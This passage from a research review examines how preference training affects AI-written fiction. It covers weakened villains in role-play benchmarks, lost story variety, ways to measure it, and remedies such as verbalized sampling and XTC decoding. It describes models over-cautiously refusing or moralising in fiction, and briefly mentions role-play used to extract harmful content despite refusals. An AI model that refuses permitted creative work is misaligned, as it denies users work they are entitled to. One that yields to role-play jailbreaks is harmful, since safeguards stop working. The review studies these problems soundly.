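*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. It used 211 character profiles, about half based on existing films and series and half invented. GPT-4o classified 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. Three people who checked a sample of 40 agreed with it 90% of the time.

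Immoral characters scored lower with all five open models tested, in both single-question interviews and longer conversations. The character's fame made little difference, and neither did the profile's format (a structured list or continuous prose). So differences in how familiar the characters are don't fully explain the lower scores.

The interview scores may exaggerate the difference, because one of the five criteria is toxicity control and a convincingly nasty villain could lose points. The conversation test has no such criterion, yet the gap was proportionally larger there.

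Jun and colleagues then ran the conversation test on three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. They counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were. Fidelity measures how closely the characters match their profiles. The overall score averages fidelity with how human the characters seem and how good the story is. Higher is better in every column.

| Version | Fidelity, moral scenes | Fidelity, immoral scenes | Overall, moral scenes | Overall, immoral scenes |
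| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 15.88 | 13.44 | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 25.42 | 17.79 |
| After RLVR | 15.24 | 7.58 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

Fidelity in the immoral scenes falls by almost half at the DPO stage, while in the moral scenes it rises slightly. This is the best evidence so far that preference training weakens villains. GPT-4o judged every version, so a constant bias against villains in its judgments can't explain the drop at DPO.

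DPO still made the immoral scenes better overall, because the stories improved enough to make up for the characters matching their profiles less closely. A user who just wants an entertaining scene might prefer the version after DPO, but a novelist who has worked out a villain's motives might not.

The overall gap was 4.5 points after SFT and 6.5 points in the final model, so about two thirds of it existed before DPO. For fidelity alone, only about a third did. Jun and colleagues didn't test the base model, so the earlier part of the gap could come from SFT, the base model, the difficulty of the material, or some combination of these. In the *New Yorker* continuations described earlier, most of the drop in conflict came during SFT.

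The experiment also doesn't isolate harmlessness. If the preference data resembled those described earlier for the smaller OLMo 3 model, DPO could have weakened the villains even though few of the rankings were for harmlessness. It might have pulled all the characters towards one agreeable voice, which would do little damage to a kind character but much more to the bear who sends the other seals away.

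### What goes missing from the villain

Jun and colleagues also found that immoral personality traits in a character's profile did little to lower scores, but scores fell steeply when characters had immoral motives, especially immoral goals or moral beliefs. The bear, for example, might still be sly and quick-witted but no longer want to eat the seal. That would be softening, whereas the characters in the Maeve and Erawan example mostly lose their subtlety and keep their hostility. These failures could have different causes, and an average fidelity score would combine them.

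To check that morality itself was responsible, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral profiles to make the characters immoral. Qwen3-235B's average score in the conversation test fell from 38.1 to 15.9, or to 26.0 when they rewrote only the character's goal.

This result probably overstates the effect of morality. The model scored 29.7 on characters who were immoral from the start, nearly twice its score on the rewritten ones, so the rewriting must have introduced some other problem. A kind doctor who suddenly has an evil goal, with nothing else in the profile changed, may be confusing for anyone to play.

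There is better evidence that models can portray these characters more faithfully than they normally do. Jun and colleagues ran each model on two versions of a character profile, one complete and one with the immoral parts removed, and then exaggerated the difference between the model's predictions. This raised fidelity in immoral scenes from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small without further training, so the models must already have had much of the ability.

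The villains' lines remained mostly harmless as well. After the change, a safety classifier flagged 0.7% of the Qwen villains' lines as unsafe, up from 0.3%, and 0.5% of the Mistral Small villains' lines, up from 0.2%. A convincing villain doesn't seem to need much text that is dangerous outside the story, though a user who deliberately steered the conversation could get a different result.

Human raters, like the AI judge, scored moral scenes higher than immoral ones. On a five-point scale, Qwen3-8B's moral scenes averaged 3.19 and its immoral scenes 2.69. For Mistral Small, the averages were 3.63 and 3.39. Only one person rated each sample, so these ratings are a useful check but don't measure the gap precisely.

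### Willing to do wrong, but not convincing

A model could fail at villains because it won't make the choices a villain would, or because it makes them but portrays them badly. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the first possibility by giving 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with ordinary ethics, and counting how often the model sided with the character.

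The share of cases in which a model sided with the character ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Five of the 17 models did so more than half the time, so Lai and colleagues' conclusion that models systematically default to the ethical choice is true of only most of them.

Many of these characters were also ordinary people with no particular reason to behave badly, such as a trade compliance officer who has to decide whether to report a minor violation that could delay a shipment. GPT-4o gave each character values that oppose the ethical choice. But a compliance officer who reports a violation is arguably in character, so some of the low rates may reflect sensible role-play.

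Willingness and skill do seem to be different. DeepSeek-V3 sided with the character in 51% of the dilemmas, one of the highest rates, yet it was second from last at playing villains in Moral RolePlay. The two studies may have used different releases of the model. Kimi K2 did well on both tests, and the Claude models did fairly badly on both. Excessive caution could explain Claude's results, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's low villain score well.

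Preference training can also bring a model's choices closer to a character's values. Lai and colleagues did this with two small models by training them, using both SFT and DPO, on answers that followed the character's values. The models kept their general reasoning and role-playing ability. So if preference training usually weakens villains, the cause is more likely to be the answers it rewards than the method itself.

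All of these tests use models from 2025 or earlier. The newest in the conversation test, OLMo 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, both did worse with immoral characters. DeepSeek V3.2 had the best scores of the five models but also the largest gap (44.8 for moral scenes and 35.6 for immoral ones). In this small sample, better role-playing didn't automatically remove the gap.

### What developers allow

Developers' published rules generally permit villains. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists refusing to engage with fiction and moralising when nobody asked as forms of over-caution. Claude is supposed to weigh the creative value of a realistic portrayal of a crime against the chance that someone could use the information to cause harm. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited erotica and extreme gore except in creative and other contexts where such material is appropriate.

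*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes how people can use role-play to get harmful content from a model that would otherwise refuse, so some caution is reasonable. But none of these rules requires a manipulative queen to start shouting or a selfish character to become considerate, so if training causes such changes, they are side effects.

Limits on sexual content are different because developers often intend the refusals. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI delayed the mode twice, then dropped it after objections from inside and outside the company. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company described the plan as on hold indefinitely. In September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and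 ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The limits also depend on the user's age. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which it tries to apply automatically to young users. This version has tighter restrictions on violence and on explicit sexual or graphic content, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). A teenager and an adult could therefore get different responses to the same request for a horror story. Anyone using a ChatGPT refusal as evidence about preference training first has to rule out a setting like this one.

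Apple will require an 18+ rating for AI companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The rating restricts who can use these apps but doesn't change how their models write.

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is more permissive. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, cites a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up well over half of its traffic. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). That case concerns pictures, and a model that is allowed to be explicit isn't necessarily good at writing evil characters. In Moral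 RolePlay, Grok 4 ranked 13th for villains, three places below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

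## How can an effect be measured and traced to preference training?

A study can attribute a change in fiction to preference training only if it compares models that differ only in that training. Many of the studies described so far compared finished models with people, which can reveal a difference but not its cause. Open models allow better comparisons, but the prompt, the sampling settings and the human baseline can still change the result as much as the training does.

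### Choosing which models to compare

The most useful comparison is between versions of one model saved just before and just after preference training. They have the same size, original training data and way of splitting text into tokens, so none of these can explain a difference between their stories. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant mixes the effects of every later training stage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish a version of their main models from each stage, so outside researchers can't make the before-and-after comparison for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

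Even with open models, the stages of training may not follow the expected order. Karouzos and colleagues note that SFT for OLMo 3 Instruct started from the Think version, which had already been through SFT, and not from the base model. On a typical task, the second round of SFT recovered about 40% of the variety that the first had removed. Anyone who compared only the base model with Instruct after SFT would see one moderate loss instead of a large loss followed by a partial recovery.

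### Separating the prompt format from the training

A base model continues ordinary text, while a trained assistant takes input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's request from the reply. A study that gives each model its usual input therefore changes both the format and the training.

The format alone can make a large difference to variety. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), each model wrote 50 metaphors about time. With the template, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the same models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that templates reduce variety in creative tasks even when sampling is very random.

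One control is to test the trained model both with and without its prompt template. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) did this with five small open models and compared them with their base versions. The plain-text prompt contained a story idea from Reddit, a line announcing the story and the first 20 tokens of a human story. The trained models wrote less varied stories than the base models on every measure, and the template usually reduced variety further.

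Removing the template may also make the writing worse. *The Price of Format* found that the quality of answers depends mainly on whether the format matches the one used in training. Some of the extra variety without a template could therefore be bad writing, so a study that uses this control should also check quality.

The opposite control gives the base model the assistant's instructions as ordinary text, without the template. Li and colleagues used this control in their study of narrative flattening. The table shows their results for *The New Yorker*, recalculated on matched stories, so the figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.

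| Version and prompt | Unevenness of topic jumps | Conflict and surprise | Style spread (human = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | 0.101 | 41.0% | 1.00 |
| Base model, story only | 0.093 | 79.0% | 3.02 |
| Base model, with instructions | 0.100 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| After SFT | 0.086 | 36.5% | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.079 | 22.0% | 0.34 |
| After RLVR | 0.079 | 20.7% | 0.37 |

The instructions alone reduce the style spread from 3.02 to 0.70, which is over 90% of the drop that would be attributed to SFT in a simple comparison. They explain much less of the drop in conflict and surprise. They don't explain any of the drop in unevenness, since they move the base model closer to the human text on that measure. In the other two story collections, the instructions barely change any of the three measures, so the result of this control on one collection may not apply to others.

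None of this affects the comparison between the SFT and DPO versions, which use the same template.

### Temperature and length

Each version of the model should write at the same temperature. Sampling raises the model's next-word probabilities to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them to total 100%. If three possible next words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to 61%, 26% and 13%, and a temperature of 1.2 changes them to 47%, 31% and 22%.

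Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version of a model at a temperature of 0.6, Peeperkorn and colleagues at 1.0, and Li and colleagues at 1.2. No single temperature suits every version. A base model shows less of its variety at a low temperature and can ramble at a high one. The three studies' findings also differ on whether SFT or DPO removes more variety. This may be partly because they used different temperatures, although their models and measures differ too. A better design would repeat the test at several temperatures and compare how varied the versions are when their stories are equally good.

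Length is harder to control because models don't reliably follow instructions about it. Li and colleagues asked for continuations as long as the human ones, which averaged 875 words for *The New Yorker*, but the SFT version averaged 732 words and the RLVR version 642. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the same number of sentences from each story. For models that reason before answering, they should also measure only the story and not the reasoning, as Karouzos and colleagues did.

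### Free writing or continuing a human story

Free writing shows a model's own choices of character, setting and plot, so it suits a question such as how often lighthouses appear in the model's stories. However, a base model may respond to "write a story" with something that isn't a story.

Continuing a human story avoids that problem and provides a human ending for comparison. But the human text also supplies the characters, mood and voice, so the gap between models is probably smaller than in free writing. Li and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as a lower bound. A continuation also shows little about which settings a model tends to choose if the human text has already established one.

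The 20-token openings that Peeperkorn and colleagues used get the base model started while giving it little information about the plot. However, each of the 50 stories for a prompt began with a different person's opening, so some of the measured variety came from people. Peeperkorn and colleagues also stopped every story at 500 tokens, which can cut off the ending. A study of ambiguous endings would do better to give the model most of a human story, for example the first 90% of its sentences, and let the model finish it.

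### The human baseline and the number of stories

Ideally, the human stories are written for the same prompts as the model's. Peeperkorn and colleagues found 53 prompts on Reddit with at least 50 human stories each, collected before AI writing was common. For each prompt, they could compare 50 human stories with 50 by a model. StoryScope has only one human story per prompt, which is enough to measure how human and AI stories differ on average but not how much human stories vary for the same prompt.

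The result also depends on which human writers serve as the baseline. The trained OLMo model looks much flatter next to *The New Yorker* than next to the amateur stories on StoryStar. A company that wants to help hobbyists could reasonably choose a different baseline from one that wants to help novelists.

A study needs many prompts and many stories for each prompt. If a model writes one story for each of 1,000 prompts, the stories may differ only because the prompts do. With 1,000 stories from a single prompt, the result may depend on that prompt's wording. Hamilton and Mimno generated their 20,000 stories for $180, so cost needn't be a barrier for small models.

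Larger samples give more precise results. If half of 16 stories contain a lighthouse, the 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points. With 1,000 stories, it is about 3 points. When a study has several stories per prompt, researchers should calculate the margin by resampling whole prompts, because stories that share a prompt tend to be alike.

### Measures of variety and what they miss

Suppose three models finish the story of the bear on the ice like this:

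> A. She walked out towards the voice. It was the seal.
>
> B. She walked out towards the voice. It was the wind.
>
> C. Across the frozen lake she went, and found her friend alive.

A and C have the same outcome, and B has a different one. But A is more similar to B than to C when measured by n-gram overlap, which counts shared sequences of words. A and B share seven of their eight three-word sequences, while A and C share none.

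*Echoes in AI* (2025) makes the same point with 100 GPT-4 continuations of a Franz Kafka short story. Word counts can show that "bakery" appears often, but they can't measure how often the plot repeats. N-gram measures also depend on length, so a set of long stories can look more varied just because it contains more unusual words.

A single total for n-gram variety can miss repeated wording. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the sampling of older base and RLHF models so that both had similar n-gram variety, then collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. In the RLHF models' answers, the most common sequence of ten words or word pieces appeared in about 60 of the 100 answers to a prompt, on average. The text between these repeated phrases varied a lot, which kept the total high.

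Average embedding similarity comes closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns each story into a list of numbers, as in the topic-jump measure, and the researcher averages the similarity of every pair (120 pairs for 16 stories). A and C should score as related, but A and B may also score as very similar because they differ by only one word.

The average distance between stories can also be the same whether or not the stories fall into groups. Suppose a set of 16 stories consists of eight copies of one story and eight copies of another that has nothing in common with it. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the average distance between stories is 0.53. A set of 16 different stories, each 0.53 away from every other, has the same average.

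The Vendi Score, used earlier to measure how many of OLMo 3's stories were really different, separates these two cases. It gives 2 for the two groups of copies and about 7.7 for the 16 different stories. The score still depends on the embedding model, so it misses the difference between a seal and the wind if the embeddings don't capture it.

Another measure is how often stories contradict each other. By this measure, the final OLMo 3 models still wrote stories that contradicted each other more than they agreed (1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, where values above 1 mean net contradiction). These values are hard to interpret for fiction, because two stories about different bears don't really contradict each other when one bear eats the seal and the other doesn't.

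### The chance that two stories match

The collision measure that Skobelev and colleagues used is simple to calculate. If the possible answers to a prompt have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the chance that two independent answers match is

$$C = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \cdots$$

Dividing 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen stories share a title gives the effective number of titles. In Hamilton and Mimno's collection, 56% of Claude's stories had the same title. Even if all the other titles were different, two stories would share a title about 31% of the time, which is as repetitive as choosing between about three equally common titles.

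Whole stories almost never match word for word, so a researcher has to choose a feature to compare, such as whether they contain a lighthouse. About 51.2% of the stories in the collection do, so the chance that two random stories both contain one is $0.512^2$, or about 26%. For two human stories on Reddit, the chance is less than one in a million, although those writers were responding to many different prompts.

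Counting a pair as a match when neither story has a lighthouse would be a mistake, because a model that never mentioned lighthouses would then score 100% and look completely repetitive. Here, these pairs would add another 24% and bring the total to 50%.

The 26% also pools four models, so it understates how often two stories by the same model would both contain a lighthouse if the models use lighthouses at different rates. If lighthouses appeared in 90%, 60%, 40% and 15% of the four models' stories, the overall share would still be about 51%, but two stories by the same model would both contain one 34% of the time on average.

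This measure is easy to understand and makes it easy to compare models with people, but it covers only the chosen feature. For example, a developer could stop a model from putting lighthouses in its stories, and the model could still always write about a lonely old man with a secret.

### Predictive loss on unseen fiction

All of these measures need the model to write something. Predictive loss instead tests how well it anticipates what people wrote. For a human story with $T$ tokens, the loss is

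$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 3.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens at each step. If preference training makes a model less able to produce certain kinds of fiction, its loss on those kinds should rise.

Averaging over a whole story could easily hide such a change. Suppose people leave a story open 20% of the time, and a trained model does so once in a million. On a story with an open ending, the trained model's total loss is about 12 points higher than that of a model that matches people. Over 2,000 tokens, that adds only 0.006 to the average loss per token. It would be better to measure the loss separately on endings, villains' lines or unreliable narrators' excuses.

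Li, Shi and colleagues found that RLHF models from 2023 and 2024 predicted human text worse than their base models did. This held for nine collections of text, including chat data similar to what the models had trained on, and generally still held after further training on each collection. None of the nine was a fiction collection, and the study compared base models with finished ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Repeating it on recent short stories with the SFT and DPO versions of a newer open model would take fairly little compute.

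Predictive loss doesn't measure what a model will write by itself. When RLHF models in that study continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of almost 90%, compared with less than 70% for base models. On human text, their predictions were slightly less confident than those of the base models. A model may therefore predict an unusual human story reasonably well and still never write one like it.

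Skobelev and colleagues' guarantee about variety doesn't help much with whole stories either, because it depends on the square root of the model's total excess loss over a perfect model of human writing. An excess of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. The chances of a match can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee then rules nothing out. It is more useful for short answers to survey questions.

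The test stories must also be new to the model, which could otherwise have memorised them. Karouzos and colleagues checked the post-training data for overlap with their tests and found almost none for the creative-writing prompts. Their check doesn't rule out overlap with the much larger original training data, so the safest choice is fiction that first appeared after the developers collected those data.

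### Checking AI judges against people

Judging whether a narrator is lying, or whether a story explains its theme, requires reading the story. AI models can do this for thousands of stories, but researchers have to check their judgments.

Simple agreement rates can be misleading. Suppose two readers each mark 10% of narrators as doubtful, and they agree on 90% of the stories. That sounds good, but if they had marked stories at random they would still have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

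$$\kappa = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} = 0.44$$

StoryScope compared Gemini's answers with those of two human annotators. Gemini's kappa was 0.91 with one and 0.77 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.74. Russell and colleagues also hid which source had written each story during the comparison that produced their questions. Both steps are good practice, but the annotators checked only 240 answers, fewer than one for each of the 304 questions. Overall agreement could therefore be excellent even if Gemini were poor at a particular question, such as whether a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes.

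Gemini also gave very consistent answers when it read the same stories five times (0.90 on a similar scale). Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a judge could miss the lying bear's lies every time.

A check also has to cover the kind of text being studied. For the emotion classifier in the narrative flattening study, three people labelled 1,000 sentences, and their agreement with the labels used to train the classifier was 0.68 (kappa). Those sentences came from existing literary prose, not from the OLMo continuations.

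Li and colleagues estimate that classifier errors would make a true gap of about 20 percentage points between people and the model look like 10. This estimate is right if the classifier makes the same errors on both kinds of text, but it may not. StoryScope found that AI stories name emotions less often than human stories do, and a classifier might recognise anger in "she was furious" but label "her jaw tightened" as neutral. If OLMo also names emotions less often, some of its apparent neutrality could be classifier error. Labelling a few hundred of its sentences by hand would show whether it is.

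### SAGE and the need for expert readers

Literary quality is harder to check than whether a story contains a lighthouse or names an emotion, because judging quality takes some skill. In the comparison of human and AI excerpts described earlier, general readers barely agreed with each other about quality, while trained writers agreed much more. If an AI judge disagrees with general readers, the judge may be wrong, or the readers may not agree among themselves.

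Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to get around this with an AI evaluation. GPT-5-mini scored 100 stories from 1 to 5 for their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions. It scored the stories and corrected itself over five rounds, while another evaluator scored them independently.

The best part of the design is the choice of human stories. Wang and Zhou compared AI stories with classics by writers such as Chekhov and Kafka, but they also included 30 stories from commercial genre magazines such as *Weird Tales*, because most human stories would also score lower than the classics. A low score against the classics alone would therefore have meant little.

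| Stories | Culture | Emotion | Philosophy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics (50) | 3.96 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| Pulp fiction (30) | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| AI stories (20) | 2.55 | 3.36 | 2.59 | 2.83 |

The AI stories score about a point below the pulp fiction, but the classics don't score significantly higher than the pulp fiction on any of the three scales. SAGE therefore separates human from AI stories much better than it separates acclaimed from ordinary fiction, which is a serious weakness in a measure of literary quality.

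Wang and Zhou report more than 94% agreement between evaluators, but both evaluators were GPT-5-mini rather than literary critics. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within half a point of each other, which is generous when most human-written stories score close to 4. When Claude Sonnet scored 30 of the stories, it ranked them similarly (a correlation of 0.78) but gave scores about half a point lower.

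A more worrying result came from a test in which the evaluator saw only a story's title and author. The average scores changed by less than 0.1 points, even though a title gives almost no basis for judging an unknown AI story. This suggests that the scores may depend partly on something other than the text, although Wang and Zhou take it as evidence that the scores are robust.

Wang and Zhou compared SAGE's rankings with critics' established opinions for 15 pairs of stories, and 13 matched. But GPT-5-mini's training data probably included a lot of criticism of famous stories, so the model may have reproduced those opinions. A better check would have experts rate new, unpublished stories without knowing who wrote them.

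The 20 AI stories also came from a 2024 dataset of work by Mistral, Gemma and Llama models, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The study included no base or SFT versions of these models, so it can't link the low scores to preference training.

### An experiment on honesty and unreliable narrators

The following design is an illustration of how a study could isolate the effect of honesty training on fiction.

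A researcher can make two copies of one SFT model and train both with DPO on 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 80,000 are the same for both. For the honesty copy, each of the other 20,000 pairs ranks a truthful answer above a misleading one. For the control copy, each of these pairs uses the same question but has two truthful answers, and ranks the more useful one higher. The topics, answer lengths, amount of data and β should be as similar as possible for both copies.

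Before testing any fiction, researchers should check that the honesty copy is more honest when it answers ordinary questions. If it isn't, similar stories from the two copies wouldn't show whether training for honesty affects fiction.

Next, ask each copy for stories with unreliable narrators, using a different premise for each story. One prompt might ask the bear to explain why the seal left, in a way that makes the reader doubt her. Trained readers then mark each story without knowing which model wrote it or what the study is about:

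- Is there good reason to doubt the narrator?
- Which words or events give that reason?
- Does the text say outright that the narrator is lying or mistaken?

A story succeeds if readers doubt the narrator, can point to the cues, and find no outright explanation. The story in which the bear blames the red patch on a sunset would succeed, but the one in which the bear admits that it "was not the sunset" would fail. Readers should also see some stories with trustworthy narrators, because people who expect every narrator to lie will find cues in any story.

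Suppose the control copy succeeds 60% of the time and the honesty copy 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of stories needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times0.40+0.45\times0.55)}{(0.60-0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

The 170 stories must be independent, so each needs its own premise. Ten stories about the bear would contain less information than ten about different narrators. Readers' errors increase the number of stories needed. If readers misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the expected difference shrinks from 15 points to 12, and each model needs about 270 stories.

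Two training runs with the same data can also produce somewhat different models. If success rates typically vary by 5 points between runs, the gap between two single runs could easily be 7 points by chance. More stories wouldn't fix this, so each copy needs several training runs with different random seeds.

The original SFT model should also write the same stories. If it succeeds 60% of the time and each copy succeeds only 45% of the time, preference training has lowered the success rate, but the honesty pairs aren't the cause.

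Adding two sets of stories, one with open endings and one with truthful narrators who have unpleasant voices, would help distinguish the three ways described earlier that training for honesty could affect fiction. If only the stories with lying narrators get worse, the model is probably treating the narrators' lies as its own.

### Adapting the experiment to harmlessness

For harmlessness, the 20,000 special pairs would rank a safe answer above a harmful one. The control copy would get pairs on similar subjects in which both answers are safe. The stories would feature villains, and readers would mark whether each villain fits the description and whether the response contains a refusal, a softened villain, moralising, or shouting in place of manipulation. A character fidelity score like the one in the OLMo 3.1 experiment could supplement these marks but not replace them.

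Training might make all characters worse, so the test also needs kind characters for comparison. The main result would be how much more the success rate drops for villains than for kind characters. Detecting a 15-point difference between the two drops takes about 340 stories of each type from each model, twice as many as before, because the calculation now combines four uncertain success rates instead of two.

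It would also be useful to test selfish but harmless characters, since models in the earlier role-playing test had nearly as much trouble with them as with villains. If training on harmlessness pairs weakens the portrayal of villains but not of selfish characters, training against harm is the likely cause. If both portrayals weaken by the same amount, the model may have learned to make every character considerate.

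Training for honesty and training for harmlessness could also interact, since a manipulative villain is both dishonest and harmful. Researchers could test this by comparing four copies of a model, trained on honesty pairs, harmlessness pairs, both or neither. Each kind of pair might do little damage to the fiction alone, while the two together might lead the model to write a bear who warns a seal about thin ice instead of luring her onto it.

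## What restores variety, and at what cost?

A user can get more varied stories from a trained model by wording the request differently. Developers can increase variety further by changing how the model picks its words or how they train it. These methods usually make the stories somewhat less coherent or relevant, and some require running a second model alongside the first.

### Asking for five stories instead of one

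Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also proposed a way to counter the collapse without training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five stories about a bear, each with its probability, instead of one story. The model writes all five in one reply.

Verbalized sampling increases variety by asking a model for a set of stories with their probabilities instead of a single story. The proposed explanation is that a model answers a request for one story with the most typical story, but answers a request for a set with the most typical set, which contains different stories. When asked directly for a story about a bear, the model repeatedly wrote about an old bear ambling through the forest. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a bear who wakes from hibernation in a maze of glass trees and another, named Bernard, who works as a tax accountant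 in Seattle.

The table compares separate requests, a plain request for several texts at once, and verbalized sampling. The automatic score rises as texts differ more in meaning. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | Separate requests | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems, automatic | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
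| Stories, automatic | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For stories, verbalized sampling produces 1.6 times as much variety as separate requests on the automatic score, and for jokes 2.1 times as much. Asking for several texts at once accounts for about 60% of that gain in stories and almost 90% in jokes. But human raters found stories requested together in a plain list hardly more varied than stories requested separately, and noticed a difference only when the prompt mentioned probabilities. So the probabilities do seem to matter for stories, although a gain of 0.32 on a four-point scale is modest.

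Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't harm quality, which slightly overstates their results. The basic version lowered an AI judge's scores by about 4 points for two smaller models and about 3 for two larger ones, on a scale where poems typically scored in the low 60s. Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned before writing, and the larger models then scored slightly higher than with separate requests. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did poorly at comparing AI stories in LitBench, so neither the losses nor the gains are strong evidence of a change in quality.

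The method also works better for short pieces than long ones. Quality drops if the model has to produce too many candidates in one reply, and somebody still has to choose among them. A user who wants something odder can ask only for responses with a probability below, say, 1%. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower probability limits produced more variety.

### Why a higher temperature damages text

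Raising the sampling temperature is the traditional way to restore variety, but it works badly for stories because it makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step. This can help when the model is choosing what a character does next, since many options would work, but it can also cause errors when the model is finishing a word that has only one correct ending.

The small risk of a bad token at each step adds up over a long text. If a model picks a nonsensical token once in 10,000 steps, a story of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing none. If a higher temperature raises the rate to one in 1,000, the chance falls to 37%. Each mistake can also lead to more, because the model continues from the text it has already written.

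Slocum and colleagues show this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature, both of the DPO model's stories printed in the paper are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one story is about a Dr. Amari and a sister with cancer. In the other, Dr. Amelia "felded" her sibling's hand, and the text soon turns into fragments of computer code.

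*XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that changes only the steps where a model has several good options. The rule finds every token with a probability above a threshold, such as 10%. If there are at least two, it can remove all but the least likely of them. If there is only one, as when the model is completing a word, it removes nothing.

Suppose a model is about to name a character, and each name is one token. Elara has a probability of 60%, Mara 20%, Lena 12%, and all other names together 8%. XTC removes Elara and Mara and rescales the rest, which puts Lena at 60% and the other names at 40%. If it did this every time, Lena would become as common as Elara was. If it did this half the time, Elara would fall to 30% and Lena would rise to 36%, so the names would vary more. Weidmann and colleagues can set how often XTC acts, but in their main creative test they applied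 it at every step with two or more eligible tokens.

Raising the other names' share from 8% to 40% is also risky, because the least likely tokens include the bad ones. In one comparison, XTC worked best when combined with a filter that removes very unlikely tokens.

People who compared paired responses from Gemma 3 27B preferred the XTC version for creativity 62.3% of the time, and in most comparisons rated it at least as good for quality and fluency. On an instruction-following test with Llama 3.3 70B, an XTC setting that kept most of the gain in variety lowered the score by at most 1.7 percentage points, while a temperature that produced the same variety of wording lowered it by 8.8. XTC therefore works better than temperature, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it mainly helps people who run open models themselves.

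### Letting a base model write some of the words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a base model and an assistant write the same text together, to combine the base model's variety with the assistant's polish. Ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into about eight groups with different meanings, while ten from the assistant version fell into fewer than three. But reward model scores averaged 1.3 for the base model's answers and 7.6 for the assistant's.

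In their best method, the base model writes the next word when it is uncertain, meaning that its most likely token falls below a set probability. The assistant writes the rest, along with punctuation and formatting. In a story about a bear, for example, the base model might make the bear an accountant, and the assistant would finish the sentence. The base model contributes most near the beginning, which suits fiction because the opening often establishes who the story is about.

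Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in variety and quality over the best rival methods that need no training. Four expert annotators judged the combined model's answers more creative than the assistant's for 80% of prompts in one dataset and 62% in another. The annotators also rated the combined model's answers higher for quality, even though the reward model scored the two sets of answers about equally.

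Two control experiments help explain the result. When Wang and colleagues switched between the models at random, the wording became more varied but the meaning hardly did. Combining two different assistants gained little. The variety therefore seems to come from the base model, and it matters where in the text that model is used.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later applied the same method to four models and found less consistent benefits in stories. The combined model's stories varied more in meaning than the ordinary assistant's in only two of the four.

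Pushing the method too far towards variety can also cause one of the models to end a story before the plot is over. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting such texts by their length and starting again. In fiction, early endings could also distort measurements, since a story cut off mid-plot might look like one with a deliberately open ending.

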